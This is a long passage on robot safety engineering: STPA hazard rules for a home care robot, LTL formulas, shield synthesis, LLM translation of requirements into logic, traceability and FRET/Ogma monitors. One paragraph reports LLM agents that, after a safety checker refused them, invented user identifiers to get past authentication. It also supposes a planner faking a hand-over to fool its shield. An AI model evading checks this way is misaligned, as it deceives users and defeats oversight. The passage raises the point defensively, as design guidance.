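Sometimes the sensors support neither answer, for example when an open fridge door hides whoever is behind it, or when someone at the hob has her back to the camera and the robot can't tell who she is. The context table for UCA-1 already has "unknown" as a value, but it doesn't show how to calculate that value when a predicate has several parts.

The usual method is Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic, which orders the values as false, unknown, true. "And" takes the lowest value and "or" takes the highest, as with STL margins, while "not" leaves unknown unchanged. Suppose `attended` means "a capable adult is in the kitchen, and she is awake and aware of the hob". If the kitchen is empty, the first part is false, so the whole is false whatever the second part is. If a capable adult is there but may be dozing, the whole is unknown.

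The rule itself can then come out as unknown. With the zone on, attendance unknown and a command to leave, UCA-1 is neither satisfied nor violated, but a shield still has to pass the command or block it. The designers have three choices, which work out differently for the two rules:

| Response to "unknown" | UCA-1, a command to leave | UCA-2, a zone still on |
|---|---|---|
| Treat it as unsafe | The robot stays, perhaps all evening if the camera has failed | The zone goes off, perhaps while somebody is cooking |
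| Ask a person | The robot leaves a few seconds later | The cook can keep the zone on by answering |
| Wait for a better reading | Safe, because the robot stays in the meantime | Safe only briefly, because the pan keeps heating |

For UCA-1, waiting does almost no harm. The robot could wait five seconds in case the fridge door closes, then ask "Are you watching the front left ring?" and treat 15 seconds of silence as a no. For UCA-2, this uses up 20 of the 120 seconds.

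Asking the resident is also unreliable. If she hears the question ten times a day, she will start saying yes without looking. A child may answer for her, or she may say yes and then forget, which is a real risk among the people most likely to have such a robot. The robot therefore has to identify who answered and treat the answer as valid for only a limited time.

### Why new cases keep turning up

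Two philosophers gave reasons to think an engineer can't settle every hard case in advance. One of them, Friedrich Waismann, introduced the term "open texture" in "Verifiability" (1945) for a feature of nearly all words about the physical world. However exactly such a word is defined, something can happen that nobody considered when defining it. Waismann distinguished this from vagueness, which a more exact rule can fix, for example by replacing "too close" with "closer than 1.75 m". One of his examples of open texture is an animal that looks and behaves like a cat and then grows to a gigantic size. Nobody has decided whether it would still be a cat, because nobody has needed to.

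H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. A motor car is clearly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether an electric toy car counts. Hart thought that until the toy car turns up, the people who made the rule have not only failed to foresee it but also haven't decided how much they value a quiet park against children's play.

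Whether a pan is "unattended" also depends on what the rule is meant to prevent. The resident might watch her pan from the garden through a camera on her phone, with an app that can switch the zone off. She is probably attending to it if the rule is only about fire, but not if it is also about a visiting child who might pull the pan down. A blind cook is a harder case for the lorry rule, which would require her to have the hob in her field of view even though she monitors it well by sound, smell and touch.

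One reply is that a constraint needs only a set of situations that the robot can recognise and that clearly fall within the word's meaning, not the full meaning. The robot may leave in those situations and must stay in all others. The woman in the garden then falls outside the set, so the robot stays in the kitchen, perhaps unnecessarily but without anyone getting hurt. This only works if the engineer defines "attended" and counts everything else as unattended. If the engineer listed unattended cases instead, the robot could leave in any case missing from the list.

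The reply seems right about most new cases, but it doesn't cover a situation that meets every condition on the list and still isn't attendance. For example, a listed adult might stir the pan, put on a virtual-reality headset and stay standing at the hob. Open texture affects the approximation as well as the word, so people have to keep testing, against what happens in kitchens, whether every situation that meets the conditions really is attendance.

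### "Supervised", "secured" and "consent"

The same questions give different results for other words in the hazard analysis.

Suppose a child may take a warm drink from the robot only while supervised. A child can walk off, so the adult's last sign of attention has to be much more recent than for a pan. A cautious rule would require a listed adult within arm's reach of the child. That adult could still be asleep or impaired. The South Dakota Department of Public Safety's fire reporting form includes "asleep" and "possibly impaired by alcohol or drugs" among its human factors, alongside "Unattended Person".

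"Secured" is easier to define because it doesn't involve anyone's state of mind. A rule from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (2002) requires property on a vehicle to be stowed so that passengers have "adequate protection" if it shifts or falls. The rule describes the result but not how to check it. The home robot can check that a cup is secured by confirming that the holder registers its weight, the lid latch is closed, and the cup doesn't move when the robot tilts the tray slightly. The latch sensor may still wrongly report "closed" if there is a crumb in the hinge.

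The safe approximation doesn't work for "consent", because no combination of sensor readings is sufficient to show it. If the robot may steady the resident's arm only with her consent, an engineer can require a spoken yes within the last minute and make the robot let go at any no. But she may have said yes because she was confused or thought she had no choice. The formula can stop the robot from touching someone who has refused or hasn't answered, but the people who care for the resident still have to judge whether her agreement is real.

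### UCA-1 with every predicate defined

The finished rule uses one more operator. `O[0,60s] p`, read "once", means that `p` held at some moment in the last 60 seconds.

```
For every zone z:
G( (maybe_on(z) ∧ ¬attended(z)) → ¬leave_kitchen )

maybe_on(z) = O[0,120s] (current(z) ∨ no_reading(z))
attended(z) = for some person p:
              listed(p) ∧ in_kitchen(p) ∧ O[0,60s] acted(p, z)
```

In words, the robot gets no command to leave the kitchen while any zone may be on, unless a listed adult is in the kitchen and has dealt with that zone in the last minute.

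| Predicate | True when | If the robot can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| `current(z)` | The sensor on zone z's supply reads more than 0.1 A | `no_reading(z)` is true, including for the time before a restart |
| `listed(p)` | The camera recognises p as an adult whom the resident and her carer have listed as able to use the hob | False |
| `in_kitchen(p)` | The camera has located p inside the kitchen within the last second | False |
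| `acted(p, z)` | p turns the zone's knob, stirs or moves a pan on it, or says yes when the robot asks about that zone | False |
| `leave_kitchen` | The robot is in the kitchen and gets a wheel command, from any source, after which it could not stop before the doorway | True |

The numbers are illustrative, but the 120 seconds has some support. The ceramic hob that Hostikka and colleagues measured switched its power on and off with a period of 30 or 60 seconds, even at the maximum setting. A current sensor would have read zero half the time, and a 120-second delay covers at least two full periods.

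In the hard cases, the robot stays in the kitchen for the sleeper, the child and the phone call. It also stays when the neighbour is watching the pan, unless somebody has added him to the list. The blind cook counts as attending because the definition relies on touch and speech, not on where she is looking. If the phone call happens while soup is simmering, the robot has little reason to stay, but it still does and lets its tea get cold.

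These gaps remain:

- The cook may leave or fall asleep after the robot has gone. This case depends on UCA-2 and the stove guard.
- A listed adult who has just stirred the pan counts as attending for up to a minute, even if she has fainted or put on a headset.
- Someone may turn on the wrong zone, which Hostikka and colleagues mention among the causes of hob fires in Finland. Turning the knob counts as an act, so the robot treats the zone as attended although nobody knows it is on.
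- The camera may mistake a visitor for a listed adult.
- A hob with off-periods longer than 120 seconds would appear to be off.
- A visitor can still push the robot through the door.
- If someone calls for help from the bedroom, the robot can switch the hob off at once, but the rule still holds it in the kitchen for two minutes, until the current has been off for long enough. A hob that confirms by radio that it is off would remove most of the delay. Without one, the designers have to decide whether the call for help overrides the rule.

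## Checking the formulas before a shield enforces them

UCA-1 now has a formula with every name defined. The home robot has about a dozen other rules, written at different times to prevent different hazards. A faulty rule in a monitor causes false alarms or missed violations, but in a shield it can do more harm because the shield acts on it, for example by locking the arm while someone is trapped behind it. Software can find rules that contradict one another, rules that never trigger and rules that no controller could follow. Usually a person has to check whether a rule means what the analyst intended, and this check matters more now that language models can write the formulas.

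### Rules that contradict one another

Suppose the robot has two rules. It must stop and stay still while somebody is near, and it must move away if it has pinned somebody against a worktop.

```
Stop:       G( person_near → ¬move )
Move away:  G( person_pinned → move_away )
```

Suppose one rule forbids `move` when a person is near the robot, and another requires `move_away` when the robot has pinned someone. Anyone pinned is also near the robot, so the shield would have to block movement and command it at the same time. A common check for contradictions tests whether the formulas are satisfiable, meaning that at least one trace satisfies all of them. These two rules pass that check. The software treats `move` and `move_away` as unrelated until an engineer adds the fact that moving away is a kind of movement. Even with that fact, the rules are satisfiable, because a trace in which nobody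 gets pinned can satisfy both.

Thomas's check finds the conflict because it examines each context separately. The analysts have already filled in one context table for giving a command and another for withholding it, so they only have to put the answers side by side. Here are the answers for `move`:

| Person near | Person pinned | Is it hazardous to give `move`? | Is it hazardous to withhold `move`? |
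|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A row with "yes" in both columns is a conflict. Petzold and von Hanxleden assume that analysts have resolved all conflicts before their tool generates a controller. Here, the analysts could restrict the stop rule to people who are near but not pinned, and let the robot back away slowly from anyone who is pinned. That works unless somebody else is behind the robot. The table then needs another variable, and the row with people on both sides is still a conflict. Letting the arm go slack may be the only safe action in that row. The hazard log should record the decision, because it puts one hazard ahead of another.

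Thomas and Leveson also describe a way to detect conflicts between safety and functional requirements early in development. The home robot has such a conflict. DCA-1 requires the robot to leave with a finished drink within 60 seconds once every zone is off or attended. UCA-1 treats a zone as possibly on for 120 seconds after its current stops. If the cook switches off the hob and walks out, DCA-1 requires the robot to leave within 60 seconds, but UCA-1 forbids it to leave for 120. A context table can miss this because each row describes a single moment and the conflict comes from two timers. The designers can fix it by using `¬maybe_on` for "off" in DCA-1, so that the 60 seconds start only when UCA-1 permits the robot to leave.

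### Rules that never trigger

The rule `G( distance < 1.75 → stop_arm )` is correct if the camera software reports metres. If it reports millimetres, the condition is true only when someone is within 1.75 mm of the arm. If that never happens, the rule never stops the arm and the formula is vacuously true, so the monitor records no violations.

An engineer can test for this by using a model checker to find out whether the condition ever holds in a model of the robot and its surroundings. Checking recorded traces is easier. In a home where people walk past the arm every day, a week of traces without a trigger almost certainly means the condition is wrong.

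This check would also have caught the older "too late" rule for UCAs, which no trace can satisfy once the context arises.

Some rules, though, are meant to trigger only when other rules fail. Suppose one rule makes the robot make an emergency stop if the arm is at working speed with someone less than 0.9 m away. This rule never triggers while the rules that slow the arm earlier are working, but deleting it would remove the backup. A better way to test whether it is useful is to switch off the earlier rules in simulation and check whether the emergency stop triggers.

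### Rules that no controller could keep

Alshiekh and colleagues call a specification realizable if some system can satisfy it on every trace, whatever inputs arrive. A specification is satisfiable if at least one trace satisfies it. `G( distance ≥ 0.9 m )` is satisfiable, because people might stay away, but it isn't realizable, because the robot can't prevent them from coming closer.

Other rules fail because they require knowledge of the future, like the published "too early" rule for UCAs. Suppose the designers want the arm to be slow at the last step before somebody comes near, and fast at every other step when nobody is near:

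```
G( (¬person_near ∧ X person_near) → slow )
G( (¬person_near ∧ X ¬person_near) → ¬slow )
```

For every sequence of people coming and going, some sequence of arm speeds satisfies both formulas. But the controller has to choose each speed before it knows what the person will do next, so it will eventually choose wrongly. The rules for log entry 7 avoid this problem because they depend on a distance the robot can already sense.

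Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, describe how FRET, the tool behind the dressing robot's restricted English, does this check. FRET translates requirements into formulas about the past and then into the programming language Lustre, and analysis engines test whether the result is realizable. Both the answer and any shield that software builds from the same rules depend on what the engineer assumes about people and hardware.

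### From a formula to a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to learning agents in 2017, building on earlier work by Bloem and others. Their construction fits on one page for UCA-2 ("The robot does not switch off an unattended hob zone") with a 120-second deadline. If the robot checks the hob once a minute and the deadline runs from the first check that finds the zone on and unattended, three such checks in a row are a violation.

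The software first turns the rule into a safety automaton, a state machine that processes the trace and stores only what it needs to detect a violation. This one has four states, for zero, one, two and three bad checks in a row. If a check shows that the zone is off or attended, the automaton returns to zero, unless the rule is already broken.

It also needs a model of the environment, which here means the hob, the radio and the people. We assume that the radio can lose a "switch off" message but never two in a row, and that people may come and go at any time. The model has to be conservative, which means it must include everything that can really happen and may include things that can't.

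Combining the automaton with the model gives a product, whose states record both how many bad checks there have been and whether the radio has just lost a message. After merging equivalent states, six are left:

| State | If the robot sends "switch off" | If the robot waits | Can it still keep the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: zone off or attended | Not needed | A or B | Yes |
| B: one bad check | A, or C if the message gets lost | A if someone returns, otherwise D | Yes |
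| C: two bad checks, message just lost | A | A or E | Yes |
| D: two bad checks, no message sent | A or E | A or E | No |
| E: three bad checks | Rule broken | Rule broken | No |
| F: something the model excludes | Not analysed | Not analysed | Counts as yes |

To fill in the last column, the software treats the product as a game. At each check the robot chooses to send or wait, then the environment picks any outcome the model allows. The software first removes E. It then removes any state where each of the robot's choices could lead to a state already removed, and repeats this until nothing changes. The first pass removes D, because the zone may still be on at the next check whatever the robot does. The second pass removes nothing, because sending from B leads only to A or C. The remaining states make up the winning region, from which the robot can always keep the rule.

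The shield then allows only actions that are certain to keep the robot in the winning region, so the robot has to send the message in both B and C. If it waits through the first minute, it has only one attempt left with an unreliable radio, even though the rule appears to give it two minutes to act.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield interferes as little as possible. It forbids an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation, so it forbids waiting even on evenings when the cook would have come back. With a check every ten seconds, the robot would have time to ask the cook before switching anything off, but the model would need more states.

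Their own example, a hot-water tank, has a product of 602 states. The tank holds 100 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds and can add up to 2 litres a second. The resulting shield prevents the valve from being opened above 93 litres. That number is not in the specification, and an engineer writing the rule by hand could easily get it wrong.

If the software removes the starting state too, no controller can keep the rule. Solving the game therefore also checks whether the rule is realizable.

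### When the model of the environment is wrong

Now suppose the kitchen's radio loses two messages in a row. The robot is in C when it sends the second one, the hob stays on, and the game moves to F. Alshiekh and colleagues call this a "paradise state" and count it as a win for the system, because a shield only has to work in environments that fit its model. The proof is therefore still correct even if the oil is on fire by then.

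If the designers correct the model so that any number of messages can get lost, the first pass strikes out C and D, the second strikes out B, and the third strikes out A, so no shield exists. The designers find this out before a fire happens, and they can respond by wiring the robot's control to the hob or relying on the stove guard.

They could also use probabilities. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that calculates the risk of a violation for each action in each state, assuming the safest behaviour afterwards. The shield allows an action if its risk is no higher than a threshold the user sets. Suppose each message has a 10% chance of getting lost, nobody returns to the kitchen, and the threshold is 5%. In B, sending has a risk of 1%, because both messages would have to get lost. Waiting has a risk of 10%,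 so the shield forbids it. In C, sending has a risk of 10% and waiting has a risk of 100%, so both exceed the threshold. The shield then falls back on the least risky action, which is to send again.

If the cook forgets a zone every day, a 1% risk of a late switch-off each time gives about a 97% chance of at least one late switch-off in a year.

TempestPy removes much of the programming work that used to keep shields out of ordinary machine-learning projects. Pranger and Könighofer say that the remaining requirement is a model of the environment. The library generates models automatically for the small simulated grid worlds in which they demonstrate it, but the user has to write a kitchen's model by hand. The user also has to write a function that maps each observation to a state of the model. If that function maps "camera has lost the cook" to "cook is at the hob", the shield will look up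 the correct action for a cook at the hob, even if the cook has moved.

The planner can undermine a shield too. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, discusses an experiment with agents that carry out transactions for users. A checker blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After a refusal, they often invented user identifiers to get past the authentication check. The experiment used two fairly small open models, and nobody has replicated its figures. But the home robot's planner could do something similar by signalling a false hand-over, so the shield should take its inputs from sources the planner can't write to.

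### How SELP and RoboGuard produce rules

A robot that takes spoken commands may need a rule that nobody wrote in advance, and some systems have a language model write it. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) describes SELP, a system by Wu and colleagues that translates safety constraints from ordinary language into LTL. SELP turns each formula into a Büchi automaton, which is like a safety automaton but can also express that something must eventually happen. The automaton then restricts the language model while it writes the robot's plan, which is called constrained decoding. If the constraint is UCA-1 and the plan so far leaves an unattended zone on, the model can't choose "leave the kitchen" as the next step.

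In simulated drone navigation, SELP achieved 95.2% safety, compared with 37.6% for GPT-4 without constraints. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the tests covered only short tasks, but there is still a good case for putting a rule in an automaton instead of a prompt. An automaton applies the same rule however long the task runs, whereas *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* cites research in which language models performed 39% worse in conversations with several turns.

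RoboGuard, the system in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), starts from general safety rules that people wrote beforehand. A separate "root-of-trust" language model applies them to the robot's surroundings and writes LTL formulas about particular objects and places. For the home robot, "keep hot things away from children" might become "never put the blue mug on the coffee table while the child is in the living room". Software then adjusts the planner's proposed plan to satisfy the formulas. A user who gets the planner to propose a dangerous plan doesn't change the rules, because the planner doesn't write them.

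Both systems can enforce a formula strictly, even if the language model has written the wrong one. This may partly explain the unsafe commands they authorised in the SafeGate comparison.

### How often the translations are correct

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for safe agents. Their main evidence is that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from ordinary language into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, were semantically correct. Both figures come from a single benchmark, *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), not from several studies as the range might suggest. They are the scores of two models from 2024, GPT-4o without any examples (24.8%) and Gemma 2 27B after extra training on the task (34.2%).

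The tasks were stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. A parser could read 96.1% of GPT-4o's answers, and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but about three quarters of those solvable problems didn't match the one in the text. A significant share of the errors came from models using features outside the version of PDDL they had been given, such as object types. These PDDL files also describe a starting state and a goal, rather than a rule that must hold over time. Dantas and colleagues grade the certainty of this evidence "Very Low", their lowest rating. The figures show that readable output can easily be wrong, but they are a poor estimate of how well a model from 2026 would translate UCA-1.

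Results for temporal logic vary widely. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tests translation into LTL in a given context, and its own system got 27.8% right. Three models from 2024 scored lower with five examples in the prompt: Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 15.4%, GPT-4o 14.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 12.9%. The more useful result is that many wrong formulas passed the automatic checks. About 86% of the new system's formulas were well formed, satisfiable and non-trivial, so at least two thirds of the formulas that passed all three checks had the wrong meaning.

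Newer models do better on a purely logical version of the task. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, built a benchmark of 1,475 formulas, each with four English descriptions. They counted a translation as correct only if it allowed exactly the same traces as the original formula. They also ran the models on requirements from VLTL-Bench, an earlier test from *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025). These are the scores with a few examples in the prompt:

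| Model | New benchmark | VLTL-Bench requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.0% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.4% | 73.8% |
| Mistral Medium | 53.5% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 46.7% | 69.0% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 came out in the first half of 2026, and their developers have both released stronger models since. The benchmark's formulas are also harder to translate than most hazard rules. Software generated them at random, with up to 80 symbols and nine nested temporal operators, and accuracy fell as the formulas grew. The basic formula for UCA-1 has seven symbols and one temporal operator, so a model would probably translate it correctly more often than the table suggests.

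Two details suggest that the scores overstate how accurate the models would be in practice. First, Bayat and colleagues used placeholders such as "prop1", so the models never had to work out which variable stood for "unattended". *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* reports a severe drop in accuracy when a test requires this step, known as grounding. Second, the scores rose by about ten percentage points after people corrected the English. Language models had written most of the descriptions, and the researchers had to rewrite 29.3% of those paraphrases.

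Newcomb and Ochoa used real requirements, but only 15. They asked six models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, to translate each one into a formula five times, and judged all 450 formulas by hand. They conclude that such models are becoming viable assistants under human supervision.

One of the measures, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If two of a model's five translations are right, it scores 40% for one attempt, 90% for three and 100% for five. But the 100% doesn't help an engineer who can't tell which two are right.

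### Catching a wrong translation

Take the restart rule, "After a protective stop, the robot does not move until somebody resets it." A model might produce any of these formulas:

```
A:  G( protective_stop → (¬move U reset) )
B:  G( (¬reset S protective_stop) → ¬move )
C:  G( protective_stop → ¬move )
```

B is correct. A is wrong, although it looks equally good, because "until" in LTL also requires the reset to happen eventually. The realizability check rejects A because no controller can make a person press the reset button. C passes every automatic check, but it omits the reset and forbids movement only at the step when the robot stops.

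An analyst who doesn't read logic can still judge example traces:

| Trace | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, no movement, reset, movement | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Stop, then movement without a reset | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Stop, no movement, nobody ever resets | Fails | Passes | Passes |

She would call the robot's behaviour wrong only in the second trace, which leaves only formula B. VLTL-Bench includes traces that satisfy or violate each requirement, so a system can also test its own translations against them without a person. Traces are probably the best of these safeguards for someone who knows the kitchen but not the notation. But they show only the differences somebody thought to include, and all three formulas would have passed if she had seen only the first trace.

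Back-translation turns the formula back into English for the user to confirm. Bayat and colleagues do this with fixed grammatical rules, which seems wise because many of the language models' paraphrases needed correcting. A back-translation of C would leave out the reset, and most analysts would notice. But their rules translate the until operator as "holds until", so a back-translation of A would sound just like the original sentence. In everyday English, "until" doesn't settle whether the reset has to happen, so the user could confirm A without noticing the problem. According to Newcomb and Ochoa, the tool nl2spec shows which phrase produced which part of the formula. This makes a mistake easier to locate and repair, but the user still has to recognise it.

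Voting takes several translations, groups those that mean the same and picks the largest group. If each translation had a 68% chance of being right and the errors were independent, a majority of five would be right about 81% of the time. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because an awkward sentence tends to cause errors every time a model translates it. If all five attempts produce A, the vote is unanimous but wrong. Newcomb and Ochoa's consistency measure, which is based on how often a model's five answers agree, would give that model a perfect score.

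Equivalence checking compares two formulas over every possible trace, which no set of examples can do. Bayat and colleagues use the tool Spot for this. The check would find a difference between A and B that few people would think of. If somebody is already holding the reset button when the robot stops, A allows a movement command at that step but B forbids it. Finding a second formula to compare with is difficult. A benchmark has a reference answer, but a new hazard doesn't, so an engineer would have to write a formula without looking at the model's version. If both formulas misrepresent the sentence in the same way, the check won't detect the error.

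Fixed templates avoid many of these mistakes because the model doesn't write the temporal operators itself. Dantas and colleagues describe NL2LTL, a program in which a language model picks a template from a library and fills in the names. With a template for "after P, no Q until R", neither A nor C could occur. The model can still choose the wrong template or put the names in the wrong places. For example, swapping the stop and the reset in B gives a rule that freezes the robot after every reset. Some requirements fit no template, and a model forced to choose one will distort them.

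For the home robot, the rewritten UCA rules could serve as the templates. A language model could suggest a template and how to fill it in, while an engineer independently writes a second version of the formula. If the two formulas are not equivalent, an equivalence checker can produce a trace that one allows and the other forbids, and someone who knows the kitchen can decide whether it should be allowed. The analyst then doesn't have to guess which examples to check.

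None of the five safeguards checks whether the names in the formula become true only when they should. B is the right formula for the restart rule, but if `reset` also becomes true when the cat steps on the button, the robot will start moving with the cat beside it.

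## Keeping the link from hazard to running monitor

Log entry 7 began as one sentence about an arm and a person. On the robot, it is now a rule with two distances, 1.75 m and 1.95 m, that the sentence doesn't contain. If the resident later complains that the arm stops too often, an engineer will need to know where those distances came from and what changing them would break. She can find out only if somebody kept the links between the sentence and the rule. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, quote an older definition of traceability, "the ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement", and note that the links from STPA to software are often missing.

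### The chain for log entry 7

The table shows one branch of log entry 7, from the loss to an event in the robot's log. The records are invented, and the distances come from the separation formula.

| Record | Content | Reason or assumption to keep with it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss L-1 | Death or injury | The resident and her carer agreed the list of losses |
| Hazard H-2 | A moving part of the robot can hit a person | Only adults live in the flat |
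| Log entry 7 | The arm moves at working speed while a person is too close | Severity 4 out of 5, for a blow or a scald |
| Constraint SC-7 | The arm must stop before anyone can touch it | Stopping, because even a slow arm can spill hot tea |
| Formula F-7a | `G( ((distance < 1.95 m) S (distance < 1.75 m)) → stop_arm )` | The 0.2 m gap keeps sensor noise from restarting the arm |
| Predicate `distance` | From the arm to the nearest torso, leaving out anyone who is receiving a drink | Torso, because the camera often loses hands |
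| Sensor and threshold | Depth camera, 1.75 m | Walking speed 1.6 m/s, reach 0.85 m, reaction 0.1 s, stopping 0.3 s, camera error 0.1 m |
| Monitor M-7a | Part of software build 3.2 | Generated from version 4 of F-7a |
| Event E-412 | 18:42:07, distance 1.71 m, arm stopped | M-7a recorded the values |

Every record also needs a version number, a date and an author, so that people know whom to ask about details missing from the last column. Each link should include the version numbers of both records it connects. If an analyst rewrites log entry 7, the link from SC-7 still refers to the old version, so a simple script can list SC-7 as due for review.

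### What the formula leaves out

F-7a does not include severity or likelihood, so a rule that prevents a scald can have exactly the same form as one that prevents a cold cup of tea. The difference matters when two rules conflict, as the arm rule and the tray rule did over hard braking, because someone then has to decide which rule takes priority.

The loss scenario disappears as well. The analyst may have written log entry 7 with a particular cause in mind, such as camera images that reach the arm controller late. Because F-7a depends on the same late images, it can't help with that cause.

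The reason for a threshold is probably the most harmful thing to lose. Suppose a technician fits a heavier gripper and the arm now takes 0.5 seconds to stop. The separation formula then requires about 2.1 m, but if the configuration file contains only "1.75", the technician has no reason to connect that number with the gripper.

A hazard analysis and a rule each have a scope, and the two are easy to confuse. The scope of the analysis is the setting in which it held, which for the home robot is one flat with no children in it. That scope should be recorded with the hazard. The scope of a rule is the times when it applies, such as while an aircraft is flying. FRET, the NASA tool behind the dressing robot's restricted English, has a field for the rule's scope, which engineers may leave blank, according to *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025).

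Rejected readings of a vague word are also worth recording. The team measured from the torso because the camera often loses hands. With a better camera, the robot could use the shorter distance from the nearest hand, but people are unlikely to consider that option if the record contains only the chosen reading. *FRETting about Requirements* (2021) describes meetings about an aircraft engine controller in which the industrial partner reviewed the formal requirements and cleared up ambiguities. FRET's "Rationale" and "Comments" fields would be a good place to record such clarifications.

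An engineer can explain 1.75 m term by term, but a learned threshold, such as a limit on insulin, is only the number that best fitted the training runs. The record can still identify the data, the people it came from, the learning program and the error rates on people outside the training set. It should also list the changes that require retraining, such as a new patient or sensor, because nobody can work those out from the threshold.

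### Merged and split rules

One formula covers all four hazardous rows in UCA-1's context table. If the analysts later decide that one row is harmless, the engineer can't delete the formula, because it still covers the other three. She has to rewrite it, so she needs links from the formula to each row, not just to UCA-1. The merged formula also makes violations harder to interpret. In row 3 somebody has left a pan on, and in row 7 both sensors have failed, but the monitor reports the same violation for both. The violation event has to include the values of `zone` and `attendance` so that engineers can tell the two cases apart.

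Log entry 7, by contrast, became several rules. F-7a handles distance, F-7b limits speed and force during a hand-over, and F-7c checks how long ago the camera last detected the person. If someone switches off F-7c, log entry 7 still has two working links, and a report that counts entries with at least one monitor will show it as covered.

FRET allows both patterns. *Why just FRET when you can Refactor?* (2022) explains that a parent requirement can have many children and a child can have many parents, linked by their identifiers. But the link has no effect on what the requirements mean, so FRET can't determine whether F-7a, F-7b and F-7c are enough together to cover log entry 7. The team has to write down that all three must run, and why.

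### STPA tools as record keepers

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's *XSTAMPP 2.0* describes a tool that stores each part of an STPA as structured data. The tool generates context tables and LTL formulas, flags conflicting rows, and exports the results as PDFs, images or spreadsheet files. For a chain of records from hazard to monitor, the structured data are more useful than the exported report. Raeisdanaei and colleagues point out that most published STPA results are free text in PDFs, which programs can't easily analyse.

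In PASTA, which Petzold and von Hanxleden used to generate their cruise control, the analyst writes the analysis as text and the software draws the links in a diagram. *Safety Analysis of the Steam Boiler in SCCharts* (Hamann, 2024) applies PASTA to a larger system with pumps, a valve and several sensors. The diagram can show a single UCA with everything connected to it, which is what an engineer needs when reviewing one rule.

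PASTA renumbered entries automatically, so inserting a loss scenario near the top of the list could change about a hundred identifiers and take several minutes. Sometimes it wrote identifiers into the middle of descriptions. Even perfect renumbering would be a problem for a running monitor. If the old UCA-5 becomes UCA-6 in the analysis and the robot's software still cites UCA-5, the link leads to the wrong hazard without any visible error. Identifiers should therefore never change, and no one should reuse the number of a closed entry.

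Hamann also ran out of time to write the controller constraints, and some UCAs have no loss scenario. PASTA may well have improved since 2024, but no tool can keep constraints or loss scenarios that the analyst never recorded.

### From a sentence to C code

FRET, Ogma and Copilot cover the lower part of the chain. Copilot is a language for writing monitors, and Ogma connects it to FRET. Perez, Mavridou and colleagues, in *Automated Translation of Natural Language Requirements to Runtime Monitors*, go through the steps:

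1. The engineer writes the requirement in FRETISH, FRET's restricted English.
2. FRET translates it into a formula about the past.
3. The engineer enters the type of each variable and defines any that depend on others.
4. Ogma turns the formula and the variables into a Copilot monitor.
5. Copilot compiles the monitor into C code that runs in predictable time and memory.
6. The engineer writes the handler, a function that runs when the monitor detects a violation.

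The example concerns an aircraft close to stalling. In the English requirement, if the airspeed drops below 100 m/s in flight, the autopilot must bring it back to at least that speed within 10 seconds. The FRETISH version assigns this requirement to "the aircraft", so it no longer names the controller to which STPA would assign it. It also replaces "in flight" with `altitude > 0.0`. If that variable gives height above sea level, an aircraft parked at an inland airport would be treated as in flight and too slow. This hardly matters in a demonstration, but both changes happen before the automated steps begin, and no later step can detect them.

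The home robot's rule could go wrong at the same point. Here are two attempts at the first half of F-7a:

```
if distance < 1.75 the arm shall immediately satisfy stop_arm
the arm shall always satisfy (distance < 1.75 => stop_arm)
```

A FRETISH condition triggers when it becomes true, so under the first version the arm could move again one step later. The rule about entering the stop space has the same gap. The second version keeps the arm stopped while the person is near.

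In *Monitoring ROS2*, Perez, Mavridou and colleagues (2022) extended Ogma to ROS 2, widely used robot software in which programs exchange messages over named channels called topics. Ogma names the handler and the violation topic after the requirement, so a violation of ROS-001 appears on `copilot/handlerpropROS_001`. Anyone who finds the violation in a log can look up the requirement and read the original sentence in FRET's comments field.

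Three details of that version matter for the chain:

- A separate file maps each variable to a topic. If someone edits it so that `distance` comes from a different camera, the formula and its identifier stay the same but the rule changes. The mapping file needs its own version number.
- A violation message is empty, with no time or values in it. Perez and colleagues planned to add them. Stackage's *ogma-core* (2026), the package page with Ogma's list of changes, shows that since March 2025 Ogma can pass extra data to handlers.
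- The absence of a message means no violation, and the monitors run only when new data arrive. A crashed monitor or a dead camera therefore produces the same silence as a robot that obeys every rule. A regular "still running" message would tell them apart.

The tools change as well. In November 2025 Ogma's developers negated a condition in its state-machine monitors, and in September 2026 they fixed a fault that dropped some of a monitor's inputs when Ogma merged specifications. The same formula can therefore produce different monitors in different versions of Ogma. Stackage lists version 1.7.0 in its long-term collection and 1.16.0 in its nightly one, so two engineers who both install Ogma may have different versions.

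A new monitor also has to reach the robot. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (2020) notes that people normally install the drone software ICAROUS on an aircraft once and then mostly change only its settings. An engineer could therefore update a requirement in FRET while the aircraft keeps running the old monitor. The robot should be able to report which build it is running.

### Assurance cases

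An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence attached to each claim. A link from M-7a to one of these claims shows what the maker relies on the monitor for.

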